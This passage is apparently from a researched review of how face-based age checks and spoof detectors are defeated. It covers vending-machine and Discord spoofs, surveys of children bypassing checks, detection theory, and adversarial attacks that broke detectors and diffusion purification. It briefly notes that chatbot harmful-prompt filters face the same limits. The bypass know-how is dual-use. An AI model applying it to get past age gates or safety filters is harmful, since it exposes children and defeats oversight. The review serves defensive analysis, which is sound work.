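The regulator has reservations about the checks themselves, despite its conclusion on deterrence. Of 29 services that used facial age estimation, 25 cited liveness detection as a defence, but few of the services it reviewed could show that they had systematically tested their checks in real use. Just under two-thirds of those using facial age estimation applied an age buffer, most commonly requiring an estimated age of 21, below the 25 that NIST describes as typical. If four combined disguises added the average 7.7 years that Shen and colleagues measured, a check requiring an estimated age of 21 would admit anyone whose undisguised face the model puts at 13.3 or older.

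Ofcom fined the pornography company AVS £1 million over an age check that relied on an uploaded photograph, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *Lessons in online safety*. The check was too easy to spoof because a child could pass by uploading a picture of an adult.

Lavermicocca and colleagues contacted 37 providers, websites and other organisations about the weaknesses before publishing. Twelve acknowledged the warning and said they were fixing the problems or planned to, so some attacks that worked in the study may now fail.

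## Incident reports, surveys and interviews with children

Newspaper reporters spoofed face-based age checks 18 years before the Milan study. In the summer of 2008, Japan introduced age checks on its more than 500,000 cigarette vending machines. The legal age was 20. Most machines read a smoker's age card, but about 4,000 had a camera and software from the manufacturer Fujitaka that looked for wrinkles, sagging skin and other signs of age.

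A reporter from the newspaper Sankei Sports bought cigarettes from a machine in Osaka by holding up a magazine photograph of a man who looked to be in his fifties, according to Pink Tentacle's *magazine photos fool age verification cameras* (2008), an English account of the story. A machine in Kobe with different hardware accepted a picture of a celebrity in her thirties but rejected a much smaller picture. The Register's *Photos fool cigarette age-verification software* (2008) also reports the Osaka purchase, but describes the picture as a photograph of the reporter's father.

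The machines already had a kind of age buffer, since they required a driving licence from cigarette buyers who did not look well over 20, but they apparently had no liveness test.

Fujitaka admitted that photographs could sometimes fool its cameras. It said it was working on a system that would check for a real person, but could not say when the new machines would arrive. On 1 July, the day the age checks became nationwide, reporters from the Sankei Shimbun bought cigarettes in Tokyo by showing the camera the portraits on Japanese banknotes, according to Pink Tentacle. The Finance Ministry had approved the technology only days before. A surprised official called the flaw "a big problem if it's true" and promised to notify Fujitaka. Engadget's *Japan's face-authorizing cigarette machines no match for Bruce Willis photo* (2008) mentions that the machines were due for a software update. All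 these reports predate the update, so they don't show whether it worked.

### A video-game character at British age checks

On 25 July 2025, the day the child-safety duties in Britain's Online Safety Act came into force, a user of the chat service Discord posted that its face check had accepted a character from the video game *Death Stranding* as an adult. PinkNews' *Users claim Discord’s age verification test can be tricked* reported the claim as unconfirmed, but journalists soon reproduced the result. Staff at a games magazine passed Discord's check the same day, according to PC Gamer's *Brits can get around Discord's age verification*. In *Reddit and Discord’s UK age verification can be defeated*, Tom Warren describes passing Discord's check, which k-ID supplies, and Reddit's, which Persona supplies. The same character failed at the social network Bluesky, which uses Yoti.

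The Discord result is fairly solid, since two publications obtained it independently. The Reddit and Bluesky results come from one journalist, Warren, who does not say how many times he tried at Bluesky. Stories like this also start with a success, because people rarely post about a check that stopped them. Viral reports are therefore useful for identifying new kinds of attack, but not for estimating how often they work.

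Discord's check required users to open and close their mouths, and Reddit's required them to move their heads. The game character could do both. PC Gamer found that the prompt seemed to stop a still picture of a game character on a magazine cover. As in the earlier attacks with animated heads, the prompt ruled out a photograph but not a face built to move. Yoti's check rejected the character. It may have detected traces of the screen, but the cause is unknown. Some providers in the Milan tests a year later still accepted a game character.

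Persona's head of fraud, Patrick Hall, told Warren that the company had blocked "well over 99%" of these attempts. This figure is hard to assess, because the total might leave out spoofs that Persona failed to recognise. It also counts attempts rather than people, and one person can try many times.

Discord and Reddit did not immediately respond to questions from another technology site, according to Gizmodo's *‘Death Stranding’ Is Helping UK Users Bypass Age Verification Laws*. Discord has since begun inferring most users' ages from signals such as how long an account has existed, and it is adding other options, including credit cards. Discord's *Age Assurance Update FAQ* also now requires face estimation to run entirely on the user's device. These changes mostly concern privacy and choice, and the FAQ does not mention the game character or a new defence against screens. Keeping the face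 on the device protects the user's data, but it also runs the check on hardware the user controls.

### Surveys of British children

Two large surveys give a better idea of how many children use such tricks. The online safety organisation Internet Matters surveyed 1,270 children aged 9 to 16 and their parents in September 2025, about two months after the new duties began. In its report, *The Online Safety Act* (2026), 46% of the children called age checks easy to bypass, 17% called them difficult, and 32% said they had bypassed one in the past two months.

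The second survey, BMG Research's *Children’s circumvention behaviours online* (2026), questioned 2,299 children aged 11 to 17 for the British government in May 2026. It found that 39% had got round an age check at least once, and another 14% had tried and failed.

Both sets of figures cover every kind of age check, including boxes where a child types a date of birth. The table shows each method separately, as a share of all the children surveyed. BMG Research gives some figures only for children who had posed as someone older (24% of the total), so those entries have been converted to shares of all the children.

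| Method | Internet Matters, past two months | BMG Research, ever |
|---|---|---|
| False date of birth | 13% | About 11% |
| Someone else's login | 9% | Not given |
| Someone else's device | 8% | Not given |
| Software that hides the user's location | 7% | 10% |
| Someone else's identity document or details | 6% | About 4% |
| Spoofing a face check | 3% | About 1.4% |

In the last row, Internet Matters asked about using "a random photo" to pass a face check, while BMG Research counted altered images and disguises. Face spoofing is the least common method in both surveys. A false date of birth is four to eight times as common, but it is used on websites that have no age estimator to defeat.

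The 46% who find age checks easy to bypass are also judging age checks in general, not face checks in particular. Among children in the BMG survey who had encountered facial age estimation, 73% thought it effective at keeping out people their age. Only 50% said the same about entering a date of birth.

Face spoofing looks rarer than it is because far fewer children meet a face check than a date-of-birth box. In the Internet Matters survey, 53% of children had recently been asked to prove their age and 37% of those had used a face check, or about 20% of all the children. If the 3% who used a photograph all belong to this group, roughly one in seven children who used a face check tried to spoof it. The same calculation with BMG's figures gives about one in 20.

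Neither estimate is precise. The 3% amounts to about 38 children, and many of those in the BMG survey chose not to describe their method. Neither survey shows how often each method failed. Most of the children answered after a parent had started the questionnaire and handed over the device, so some may not have admitted what they had done.

### The drawn-on moustache

The best-known story from the Internet Matters research came from focus groups held in February 2026 with 23 children and 21 parents, not from its survey. The mother of a 12-year-old boy said she had caught her son drawing a moustache on his face, and that an age check had then put him at 15. Euronews (2026) retold this as proof that the trick had worked.

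The executive summary of the Internet Matters report mentions drawn-on facial hair in the same sentence as the 32% who had bypassed a check, which makes it look like a survey result. The Age Verification Providers Association, the trade body for age-check companies, asked Internet Matters about this. Its *Response to Internet Matters report* states that Internet Matters confirmed that only families in the focus groups had mentioned the method. Internet Matters writes that it reportedly worked in several cases, but gives no number.

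Nobody ran the check on the boy's bare face, so the moustache may have made no difference. Another 12-year-old boy in the focus groups said that Roblox, a gaming platform, had estimated his age as 15, apparently without any disguise. There is also reason to doubt the moustache's effect because, in laboratory tests, drawn-on moustaches got only 2.5% of correctly classified children past a threshold of 13. An estimate of 15 would let a child onto a service with a minimum age of 13, but not onto an adult website.

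The trade body argues that neither a drawn moustache nor a cartoon character should defeat credible liveness detection. It is right about the cartoon character, but liveness detection would not catch the boy with the drawn moustache, because his face is live.

### Focus groups in Melbourne

On 10 December 2025, Australia went further than Britain by barring children under 16 from holding accounts on major social media platforms. Between that month and February 2026, researchers in Melbourne interviewed 15 children aged 12 to 16 in groups of two to four. *From Phreaking to Sneaking* quotes the children at length, so readers can distinguish what they did themselves from what they had heard.

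| Method | Who described it |
|---|---|
| An older relative completes the face scan | A 16-year-old boy who did it for his sister, and a 12-year-old girl who knew of others |
| Dim lighting and a changed expression | A 14-year-old boy who did it himself |
| A video of another person's face | A 15-year-old boy who knew of the method |
| A fake beard | A 12-year-old girl, about someone else |
| Lipstick | A 13-year-old girl, about someone else |
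| Makeup that imitates facial hair | A 15-year-old boy, about a friend and people online |

Only two of these reports are first-hand. In one, the boy who stood in for his sister's face scan was 16, old enough for the account. In the other, a boy said he had passed Snapchat's face scan in the dark while trying to look older. This is plausible because poor image quality strengthens an estimator's tendency to overestimate young people's ages. But he might also have passed in good light, which he did not report trying.

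Neither of the attack studies on age estimators tested lighting or facial expression, so the interviews added something missing from the laboratory work. They can't show how common the reported methods are, because the researchers recruited through school newsletters and children talking among friends may exaggerate. Some children avoided the checks altogether. One girl didn't scan her face because she was unsure whether her parents would allow it, and another thought she wouldn't look old enough.

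Several participants did not need to deceive a camera. Two 15-year-old boys kept their accounts without doing anything, and a 13-year-old girl who lost her Snapchat account logged back in about a week later.

### Accounts kept after the Australian ban

Figures from Australia's eSafety Commissioner, the online regulator, suggest these experiences were typical. Platforms had removed 4.7 million accounts by mid-January 2026 and another 310,000 by early March, according to Millennium Post's *Social media giants are not complying with under-16s social media ban*. Many people have several accounts, so the number of children affected is much smaller. The regulator's survey of parents found that about seven in ten children with accounts on several major platforms still had access.

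A larger evaluation followed in July 2026. The regulator surveyed 803 children aged 10 to 15 and their parents just before the ban and again three months after it began. Lisa Given, in *More than 80% of kids still using social media despite ban*, sets out the main results:

- The share of children with an account fell from about 52% to 42%.
- The share using at least one restricted platform fell from 85.9% to 81.5%.
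- More than half said that platforms had not asked them to confirm their age.
- 37% had listed their age as 16 or over.
- 18% said that a platform had wrongly estimated their age as over 16.

The fall in accounts was modest. Deccan Chronicle's *8 in 10 Australian Teens Still on Social Media* (2026) names YouTube, Snapchat and TikTok as platforms with statistically significant reductions. The regulator mainly blamed platforms for using age checks ineffectively and concluded that children had "little need" for workarounds. This failure is different from spoofing, and better liveness detection would not fix it.

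The 18% with a wrong estimate could include some spoofs, but it also includes genuine faces that looked older and probably estimates based on behaviour instead of a face. A commercial poll from June also doesn't show how many children had tried to deceive the camera. It found that 31% of children had ever had a face scan, and that close to half of those, or about 15% of all the children polled, said they had passed as over 16, according to AdNews' *Most under 16s remain online, despite social media ban* (2026).

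The regulator's March compliance update identified a weakness that directly helps spoofers, which is that some platforms let under-16s repeat the same check until they passed. If a child has a 20% chance of passing each time and the attempts are independent, ten tries give an 89% chance of at least one pass. Repeated scans of the same face are not fully independent, so the real figure would be lower, but the child can change the lighting or try a different disguise between attempts. In March, the regulator began investigating whether Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube had broken the law, and the investigations were still under way in July.

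### Stand-ins and ways to stop them

Adults often help children get past age checks. In the Internet Matters survey, 17% of parents had actively helped their child do so, and another 9% had allowed it. One 12-year-old girl had her mother supply an identity document so that she could livestream on TikTok. In the BMG survey, only 4% of children said that a parent had actively helped them, but the two surveys had different respondents. Neither survey measured how often relatives showed their own face to the camera, so there is no good estimate of how common stand-ins are at face checks.

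The Age Verification Providers Association calls the borrowing of logins and devices collusion, and compares it to an adult buying age-restricted products for a minor. The comparison is reasonable, but a single age check can open an account for years, rather than covering one item as a purchase does. Completed checks at the 32 services Ofcom examined peaked in August 2025 and then declined, even though the duties stayed in force. Ofcom thinks this is probably because many services keep the first result instead of checking users again.

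The trade body suggests repeating the check regularly, which makes a stand-in less useful because the same person has to be available each time. That would probably stop a child who relies on a visiting cousin, but not one with a willing parent at home. Repeat checks also catch some children who passed by luck. A child with a 20% chance of passing each check has a 0.8% chance of passing three in a row, assuming the results are independent. This second benefit disappears if the service allows unlimited tries at each check.

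Among children in the BMG survey who had bypassed a check, 34% of those who had used location-hiding software and 25% of the others said that having to redo checks regularly would make them less likely to do it again. Larger shares chose checks that are harder to get around (44% overall) and notifying parents (39%), though notifying parents would have little effect when a parent had taken the check for the child.

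A service could keep an embedding of the face that passed the age check and compare it with the face of whoever uses the account later, as one provider in the Milan study apparently does. An older brother who passed the check for a child would then have to return for every scan. The comparison would also catch a different adult standing in later, which a new age check would not.

This would reduce users' privacy, because the service has to keep something that identifies them. Discord promises that face scans never leave the user's device, so it could not match them on its own servers. A phone could store the embedding, as it does for face unlock, but then the match would work only on that phone. The brother could also log in and hand the phone back, unless the service kept checking during use. The system would still need PAD to stop someone from using a photograph of the brother.

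**Monitoring account activity.** The trade body also proposes monitoring activity for signs that the user's age differs from the one on the account. Discord already infers age from signals such as the communities a user joins. Monitoring could reveal that someone else took the face scan for a child, without requiring another scan, because the child keeps using the account afterwards. But Ofcom has long doubted some of these age-inference models and reports that they may have missed large numbers of children. It wants services that rely on them to replace them or add another method, unless the services can show with reliable evidence that the models work.

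## Theory of detecting attacks on a learned classifier

PAD follows a common machine learning design in which a detector screens each input and a classifier then classifies the inputs that pass. Companies that run chatbots often use the same design, with a filter in front of the language model to catch harmful requests. Theorists have studied when such a detector can work, and some of their results also apply to face checks.

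### The pass rate of the pair

An attack has to pass the detector and then fool the classifier. If $D$ stands for passing the detector and $C$ for fooling the classifier, the chance of doing both is

$$P(\text{pass}) = P(D) \times P(C \mid D)$$

A spoofing attack succeeds only if it passes the presentation attack detector and fools the classifier. Its success rate is the chance of passing the detector multiplied by the chance of fooling the classifier among attacks that pass. Suppose 5% of printed photos get past a phone's detector, and the face matcher accepts 90% of those. The success rate is then 0.05 × 0.90, or 4.5% per attempt.

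A live attacker needs a different calculation. Kinnunen, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *t-EER*, a paper on measuring a detector and a matcher together, point out that a live impostor passes the detector as often as a genuine user does:

$$P(\text{pass}) = (1 - \text{BPCER}) \times P(C)$$

A liveness test treats a child with drawn-on stubble the same way as an impostor who makes no effort to look like anyone else, because both present a live face. If the test accepts 98% of live faces, it lowers the 20.8% average flip rate that Sarridis and colleagues measured for drawn stubble only to 20.4%. It stops one in 50 of these bypasses by wrongly rejecting live faces.

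Honest users can fail at either stage. If the stages reject fractions $a$ and $b$ of them, together they reject $a + b - ab$. With a BPCER of 2% and an age estimator that sends 12.6% of adults to a further check, 14.3% of adults do not get straight through.

Testers usually measure the two stages separately and multiply the results, which assumes that passing one stage does not affect the chance of passing the other. *Tandem Assessment of Spoofing Countermeasures and Automatic Speaker Verification* (2020) defends this assumption for voice recognition on the grounds that the two systems do different jobs and often come from different developers. It also concedes that the main reason for the assumption is practical, because it allows separate organisations to measure each stage, and that the errors may be related when both systems process the same recording.

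For the prints, the independence assumption makes little difference, because the overall pass rate can't exceed the 5% that get past the detector. It matters more when both stages are strict. If 10% of masks pass the detector and 10% match the owner, multiplying the rates gives 1%, but if the same well-made masks pass both stages, the true figure is 10%.

Kinnunen and colleagues, citing earlier work, note that the detector with the fewest errors may not be the best choice. For example, one detector might miss 5% of prints, all sharp, and the matcher might accept 95% of those, so 4.8% of all prints would pass both checks. Another might miss 8%, mostly blurred, and the matcher might accept 40% of those, so only 3.2% would pass both.

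### Repeated attempts

If attempts are independent, a pass rate of 4.5% becomes $1-(1-0.045)^3$, or 12.9%, over three attempts and 37% over ten.

Real attempts by the same attacker are not independent, because someone who holds the same print up to the same phone in the same room will probably get the same result each time. In the extreme case, 45 attackers in 1,000 have a print that always works and the rest have one that never does, so 4.5% of attackers pass however many times they try.

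The stubble figure is close to this extreme. The software drew the same shape on a given photograph every time, so 20.8% is the share of children whose result flipped, not each child's chance of passing on each try. A real child's second selfie would differ a little from the first, but it would go to the same model. The flip rate ranged from 0.2% to 61.4% depending on the model and dataset. Suppose stubble works 60% of the time on the model used by half of all websites, and never on the model used by the other half. After three attempts per site, 94% of children would get into the first group of sites and none into the second, for an average of 47%. Treating the attempts as independent, each with the average success rate of 30%, would give 66%.

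Attackers can raise their chance of success by learning from failed attempts. If an attacker improves the print after each failure and the chance of success rises from 4.5% to 10% and then 20%, the chance of at least one success in three attempts is 31%. Attackers can also learn from each other, so a limit on attempts does little against a method that someone else has already perfected.

### Tramèr's reduction

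All these calculations take the detector's error rate as given. A detector only has to notice that something is wrong, without working out the right answer, but Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that, for one kind of attack, this makes a low error rate only slightly easier to achieve.

The proof concerns *adversarial examples*, inputs that an attacker has changed slightly to cause a wrong answer. The attacker may move a picture $x$ by a distance of up to $\epsilon$, for instance by changing every pixel a little. A detector is robust for $x$ if it classifies the unaltered picture correctly and, for every picture within $\epsilon$ of it, either rejects that picture or classifies it correctly. Tramèr shows how to turn such a detector into a classifier that never rejects anything and is right for every picture within $\epsilon/2$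 of $x$:

1. Run the detector on the picture received, $\hat{x}$. If the detector accepts it, give the detector's answer.
2. If the detector rejects it, search all the pictures within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that the detector accepts, and give the answer for that picture.
3. If there is no such picture, guess.

Suppose the attacker has moved $x$ by at most $\epsilon/2$. The search must find something, because $x$ itself is within range and the detector accepts it. It may find another picture, $x'$, but that one can't be far from $x$:

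$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \le \frac{\epsilon}{2} + \frac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon$$

The detector correctly classifies every picture it accepts within $\epsilon$ of $x$, so its answer for $x'$ is also correct for $x$.

Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes. If a sender transmits each bit three times, as 000 or 111, the receiver can detect up to two flipped bits but correct only one.

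The search in step 2 is very large even for a small picture. If a colour picture has 32 by 32 pixels and $\epsilon$ is 8 steps on the usual 256-step scale, each of its 3,072 colour values can move by up to 4 steps either way, which gives about $10^{2931}$ pictures to search. Some methods are faster than trying them all, but Tramèr considers the problem intractable when the detector is a neural network. A fast detector could therefore exist even if the classifier built from it is too slow to run.

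Tramèr uses the theorem mainly to check whether published claims are plausible. The construction needs no extra training data, and a shortage of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a shortage of computing power. One detector's reported results implied a classifier with 75% accuracy under attacks for which the best existing classifier reached 30%. Results for 12 of 14 published detectors implied a classifier far better than any that existed. Most of the developers had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks. Other researchers later used attacks adapted to each detector to break many of them, including several of the ten covered in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017).

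The reduction also works in reverse. A robust classifier becomes a detector if it rejects any picture within $\epsilon/2$ of one that it classifies differently, though this also rejects some unaltered pictures. Results with mathematical guarantees fit the theory well. The best classifier that Tramèr cites was provably right on 39% of pictures when the attacker could change each colour value by 4 steps, and a detector from another group reached 37% at 8 steps.

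Gluch and Goldwasser (2025) proved in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* that, for classification, defending by detection is equivalent to defending by mitigation (giving correct answers despite the attack), even when both attacker and defender have limited computing power.

### Prints, computed patterns and disguises

Tramèr's theorem does not apply directly to a printed photo of a phone's owner. A matcher that recognises the owner in the print has identified the right person, and the mistake is to assume that the owner is present. PAD checks for presence separately, using evidence that the matcher learned to ignore, such as paper texture, or never receives, such as depth and heat. The theorem does not rule out a good detector of prints, and the best algorithms in NIST's test missed no ordinary prints.

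The printed glasses and hat stickers that fool face matchers are closer to adversarial examples, but the proof doesn't cover them either. It requires a measure of distance under which two images are never further apart than the sum of their distances from a third. Patch size, counted in adjacent changed pixels, doesn't meet this condition. If two copies of a picture each have one small patch, in opposite corners, each differs from the original by a small patch, but no small patch turns one copy into the other. Tramèr leaves open whether a similar theorem holds for patches.

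In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) let the attacker submit any input, however different from a genuine one. They prove that every classification task that a small enough program can learn has a single attack that fools every much weaker defender, a defence that withstands every much weaker attacker, or both. "Much weaker" means having less than roughly the square root of the other side's computing resources, so a side with a trillion units would face opponents with under a million. The theorem does not establish which of the two exists for face recognition. Because the attacker can send any data, the setting is closer to camera injection than to holding an object in front of a lens.

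Disguises are the hardest attacks to detect because the face is live. When drawn-on stubble makes a 12-year-old look 15 to an age estimator, the error is in the age estimate itself.

A detector could look for ink, but that would not catch a realistic false beard. Otherwise it has to identify the face behind the beard as a child's, which is the age estimator's job. A detector that rejected every bearded child and accepted every bearded adult would be a perfect age check for people with beards, and the gate would no longer need the original estimator for them. Unlike Tramèr's theorem, this argument does not rely on a slow search. It suggests that developers should focus on making the age decision itself resist disguise, as Sarridis and colleagues did by training a small classifier on the features of unchanged estimators.

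A result about language models supports the same conclusion. Ball, Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some models no efficient filter can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. They conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe. The proof shows that such models exist, but not that the ones in use are among them.

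### New attack species and models of the genuine face

Even though sensors can in principle expose artefacts, a detector trained on prints, screens and masks learns a boundary between those objects and genuine faces, and it may classify a new object as genuine. The range of possible attacks is unlimited, and *Learning One Class Representations for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2020) notes that even a replay, a familiar type of attack, can count as unseen if it uses a different screen.

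One proposed answer is *anomaly detection*, which models only genuine faces and rejects anything that differs too much from them. *Client-Specific Anomaly Detection for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2018) describes early systems that took this approach. *Unseen Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2019) argues that it is also practical, because developers do not have to make or collect attacks, and a system in use keeps gathering genuine faces that can extend its training set. However, a successful spoof would also enter the training set, labelled as genuine.

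The price is false alarms, since genuine faces also vary. Some people have scars or unusual glasses, and others take selfies in the dark. As a simple illustration, suppose genuine faces follow a bell curve on some measure, and a new kind of mask lies 2.5 standard deviations from the average:

| Reject anything beyond | Genuine users rejected | New mask |
|---|---|---|
| 3 standard deviations | 0.3% | Accepted |
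| 2 standard deviations | 4.6% | Rejected |
| 1 standard deviation | 31.7% | Rejected |

If ten of 10,000 visitors wear the mask, the middle setting catches all ten but also turns away about 450 honest people, so only about 2% of its alarms are correct.

*An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks* (2020) analyses a similar rule, which gives an input the label of the nearest training example but returns "don't know" if that example is too far away. A short enough distance limit makes the rule provably robust, but it may then return "don't know" for many ordinary inputs. *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (2021) proves that there is a trade-off between performance on ordinary inputs and robustness, whatever rule is used to reject inputs.

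Tramèr's definition does not fully account for this drawback, because it counts rejecting any altered picture as a success. A selfie taken in dim light is a slightly altered picture, and a website that rejects it may lose a customer. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) instead penalizes rejections by an amount that depends on how far the input differs from the original.

Ignoring known attacks also wastes information. *Learning One Class Representations* reports that detectors trained only on genuine faces do worse on known attacks than ordinary detectors, and proposes using those attacks to learn a tighter model of the genuine face. *Anomaly Detection-Based Unknown Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2020) uses no real attacks in training, but generates artificial negative examples for the network to separate from genuine faces.

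Results from Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that modelling the genuine face is not enough by itself. Their distance objective alone gave an average error of 14.2%, compared with 10.9% for an ordinary two-class detector built on the same pretrained network. Only their full method beat the two-class detector, with an average error of 9.1%.

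## Experiments with the same defences on other AI classifiers

Researchers have also tested most of the defences used at face gates on classifiers that recognise objects, steer cars or detect AI-generated pictures. The table pairs each face defence with its nearest counterpart. In most of these experiments the attacker altered an image file, whereas someone at a face gate has to alter what the camera captures. The experiments therefore test the idea behind a defence, not any particular face product.

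| Defence at a face gate | Counterpart elsewhere | Evidence on the counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Separate spoof detector | Detector of altered or AI-generated pictures | Experiments, mostly unfavourable |
| Reweighting disguised faces in training | Reweighting rare groups in training | Experiments, mostly favourable |
| Makeup removal | Purification of altered pictures | Experiments, with gains that shrank on retesting |
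| Depth, infrared and thermal sensors | Camera combined with lidar in cars | Experiments, mixed |
| Random light and prompts | Random changes to the input | Experiments, unfavourable, but the analogy is loose |
| Protected camera hardware | Signed photographs | Mostly argument |
| Detection of printed glasses and stickers | Certified defences against patches | Mathematical proof, at a cost in accuracy |

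### A separate detector

PAD puts a separate detector in front of a matcher or an age estimator. The closest counterpart for object classifiers is a detector that checks pictures for adversarial changes before the classifier uses them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten such detectors. One was a network trained to put altered pictures in an extra class. On handwritten digits, it caught 98.5% of attacks by someone unaware of the defence. Carlini and Wagner then designed attacks that accounted for the extra class, searching for pictures that the network would put in the attacker's chosen class instead. Every attack succeeded, with changes only about 10% larger on average.

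*Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) reports that ensembles of weak defences were not much harder to beat than the individual defences once the attacker targeted the whole ensemble. Combining algorithms did help in NIST's test of spoof detectors, but NIST fixed its attacks in advance, so the result doesn't show how well the combination would work against an attacker who had studied it.

By 2020, developers were testing nearly all new defences against *adaptive attacks*, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined thirteen defences from leading conferences and got past all of them. Many of the developers had reused an attack that beat an earlier defence, without adjusting it to their own. The successful attacks were usually simpler than the ones the developers had tried, but no single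 strategy worked on all thirteen defences. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that this kind of testing cannot be automated.

Detectors of AI-generated pictures do a job closer to presentation attack detection (PAD), because they look for traces of how a picture was made. They are also fragile. *RAID* (Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test set of 216,000 pictures, each altered to fool seven detectors at once. The pictures also lowered the performance of every other detector tested, although the attack had not used those detectors. Commercial services were vulnerable too. Eddoubi and colleagues say that failing the test shows a detector is not robust, but a detector that passes may still be fooled by an attack aimed at it.

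Some of the RAID detectors use CLIP or DINO, pretrained networks from the same families that recent spoof detectors use. A spoof detector could well share their weakness, but it would be easier to exploit through camera injection than with a print. The RAID changes are faint, and printing and filming a picture introduces errors that tend to hide faint changes, as Sharif and colleagues found with eyeglass frames.

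Less technical attacks can also work. In *WildFakeToolBench*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected 156 ordinary image edits from public websites and applied them to 105 AI-generated pictures. They then ran six current detectors on the edited pictures, counting only those that a detector had caught before editing.

| Detector | Average edit evades | Best edit evades |
|---|---|---|
| FakeVLM | 3% | 46% |
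| SIDA-13B | 5% | 25% |
| FakeShield | 12% | 47% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22% | 67% |
| CommForensics | 22% | 96% |
| AIDE | 23% | 100% |

The right-hand column favours the attacker because Li and colleagues tried each edit at five strengths, counted a success if any strength worked, and identified the best edit only after seeing the results. An edit that beats one detector may also fail against another. The best edit against SIDA-13B evaded it 25% of the time but evaded FakeVLM only 4% of the time.

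The researchers combined eight of the strongest edits in every possible way, which gave up to 1,275 versions of each picture. For each detector, over 80% of the pictures had at least one version that evaded it. If the versions succeeded or failed independently, a success chance of about 0.13% each would be enough to reach 80%. An attacker with a single try would do far worse, so the result matters most for services that let people test as many pictures as they like.

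### Reweighting against shortcuts

Reweighting has the best record of the defences that transfer. When disguised examples were rare, it helped all seven age estimators that Sarridis and colleagues tested. Similar methods have worked on tasks as different as recognising birds and moderating comments.

A standard test, Waterbirds, asks a classifier to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds in the training pictures appear in front of water, so the classifier can use the background as a shortcut and then fail on a duck in a forest. *GroupDRO*, a method from 2020, sorts the training examples into groups by label and background, and trains the model $\theta$ to minimise the loss $L_g$ of whichever group $g$ is doing worst:

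$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta)$$

This requires someone to label the shortcut in every training example. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) mostly avoids this labelling by training an ordinary model, finding the examples it gets wrong, and training a second model with more weight on those examples. The table gives the accuracies that *Just Train Twice* reports for the worst group in each task.

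| Task | Shortcut | Ordinary training | Just Train Twice | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or landbird | Background | 72.6% | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| Blond hair or not | Sex of the person | 47.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% |
| Toxic comment or not | Mention of a social group | 57.4% | 69.3% | 69.9% |

The improvement comes with lower average accuracy, which on the birds task fell from 97.3% to between 93% and 94% with either method. The comments task is evidence that the idea also applies to text, where a classifier may learn to treat any mention of a religion or an ethnic group as a sign of abuse.

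The methods do not transfer equally well, so a developer has to compare several on the actual task. On the age estimators, GroupDRO sometimes did worse than ordinary training. For ViT-Age, when disguised children made up 10% of the under-age examples, GroupDRO scored 82% on the worst disguise and ordinary training scored 94%.

These tests also evaluate classifiers on the same shortcuts that were present in training. A bird classifier that has learned to ignore water may still rely on some other feature of the scene. The experiments support using reweighting against shortcuts that the developer already has examples of, but provide little evidence that it works against new ones.

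### Purifying the input

Gavas and colleagues removed makeup from selfies with a diffusion model before estimating age. The general version of this defence, *diffusion purification*, tries to remove any adversarial change from any picture. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced a widely used form called DiffPure. It mixes the attacked picture $x_a$ with random noise $\epsilon$,

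$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha}\,x_a + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\epsilon$$

and a diffusion model then removes the noise step by step. The classifier receives the cleaned picture. With $\alpha = 0.9$ and colour values that run from −1 to 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32. That is about five times the largest change an attacker can make in the usual test, which allows 8 steps on the 256-step colour scale. The noise swamps the attacker's change, but the diffusion model can still make out the object and redraw it. Too much noise destroys the object as well, so the designer has to find a compromise.

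The early results were good. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of ten kinds of object, the classifier was right on 70.6% of attacked pictures, compared with 65.2% for the best earlier method that used no extra data. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs and 1,000 classes, it was right on 41% to 44%. Nie and colleagues say the process is too slow for real-time use and can't handle changes in colour.

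Later researchers attacked the same defence more effectively:

| Test of DiffPure on CIFAR-10 | Right on attacked pictures |
|---|---|
| Original evaluation, 2022 | 70.6% |
| Better-aimed attack, 2023 | 46.8% |
| Corrected attack, majority vote over ten cleaned copies | 39.5% |
| Corrected attack, one wrong answer in ten counts as a success | 17.2% |
| Smoother attack, majority vote over 128 cleaned copies | 3.1% |

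The rows are not perfectly comparable, because the last three use a larger classifier and the last one limits how different the attacker can make the picture look, rather than how much they can change each colour value. Still, the decline is much too large for these differences to explain.

An attacker needs the *gradient*, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the final answer. Calculating it through a long series of denoising steps takes a lot of memory, so the first evaluation of DiffPure used an approximation. This weakened the attack, which is partly why the defence looked strong. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) calculated the gradient through a shortened version of the process, which cut DiffPure's accuracy to 46.8% and that of a related purifier from 75.6% to 24.1%.

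In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) found further errors in the software researchers had used for these calculations. They also argue that purification has a more basic flaw because the diffusion model is itself a learned network, so attackers can steer it into drawing the wrong object, much as they would steer the classifier.

Because the noise is random, DiffPure may clean a picture successfully once and fail on the same picture the next time. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) point out in *DiffHammer* that a single test therefore understates the risk from an attacker who resubmits the picture. Each resubmission gets new random noise, whereas a fixed detector would treat the picture the same way every time. Kassis and colleagues recommend a majority vote over several cleaned copies, which raised accuracy in their test from 17.2% to 39.5%. The vote did not help against their smoother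 attack, which spreads its changes over neighbouring pixels so that noise hides them less well.

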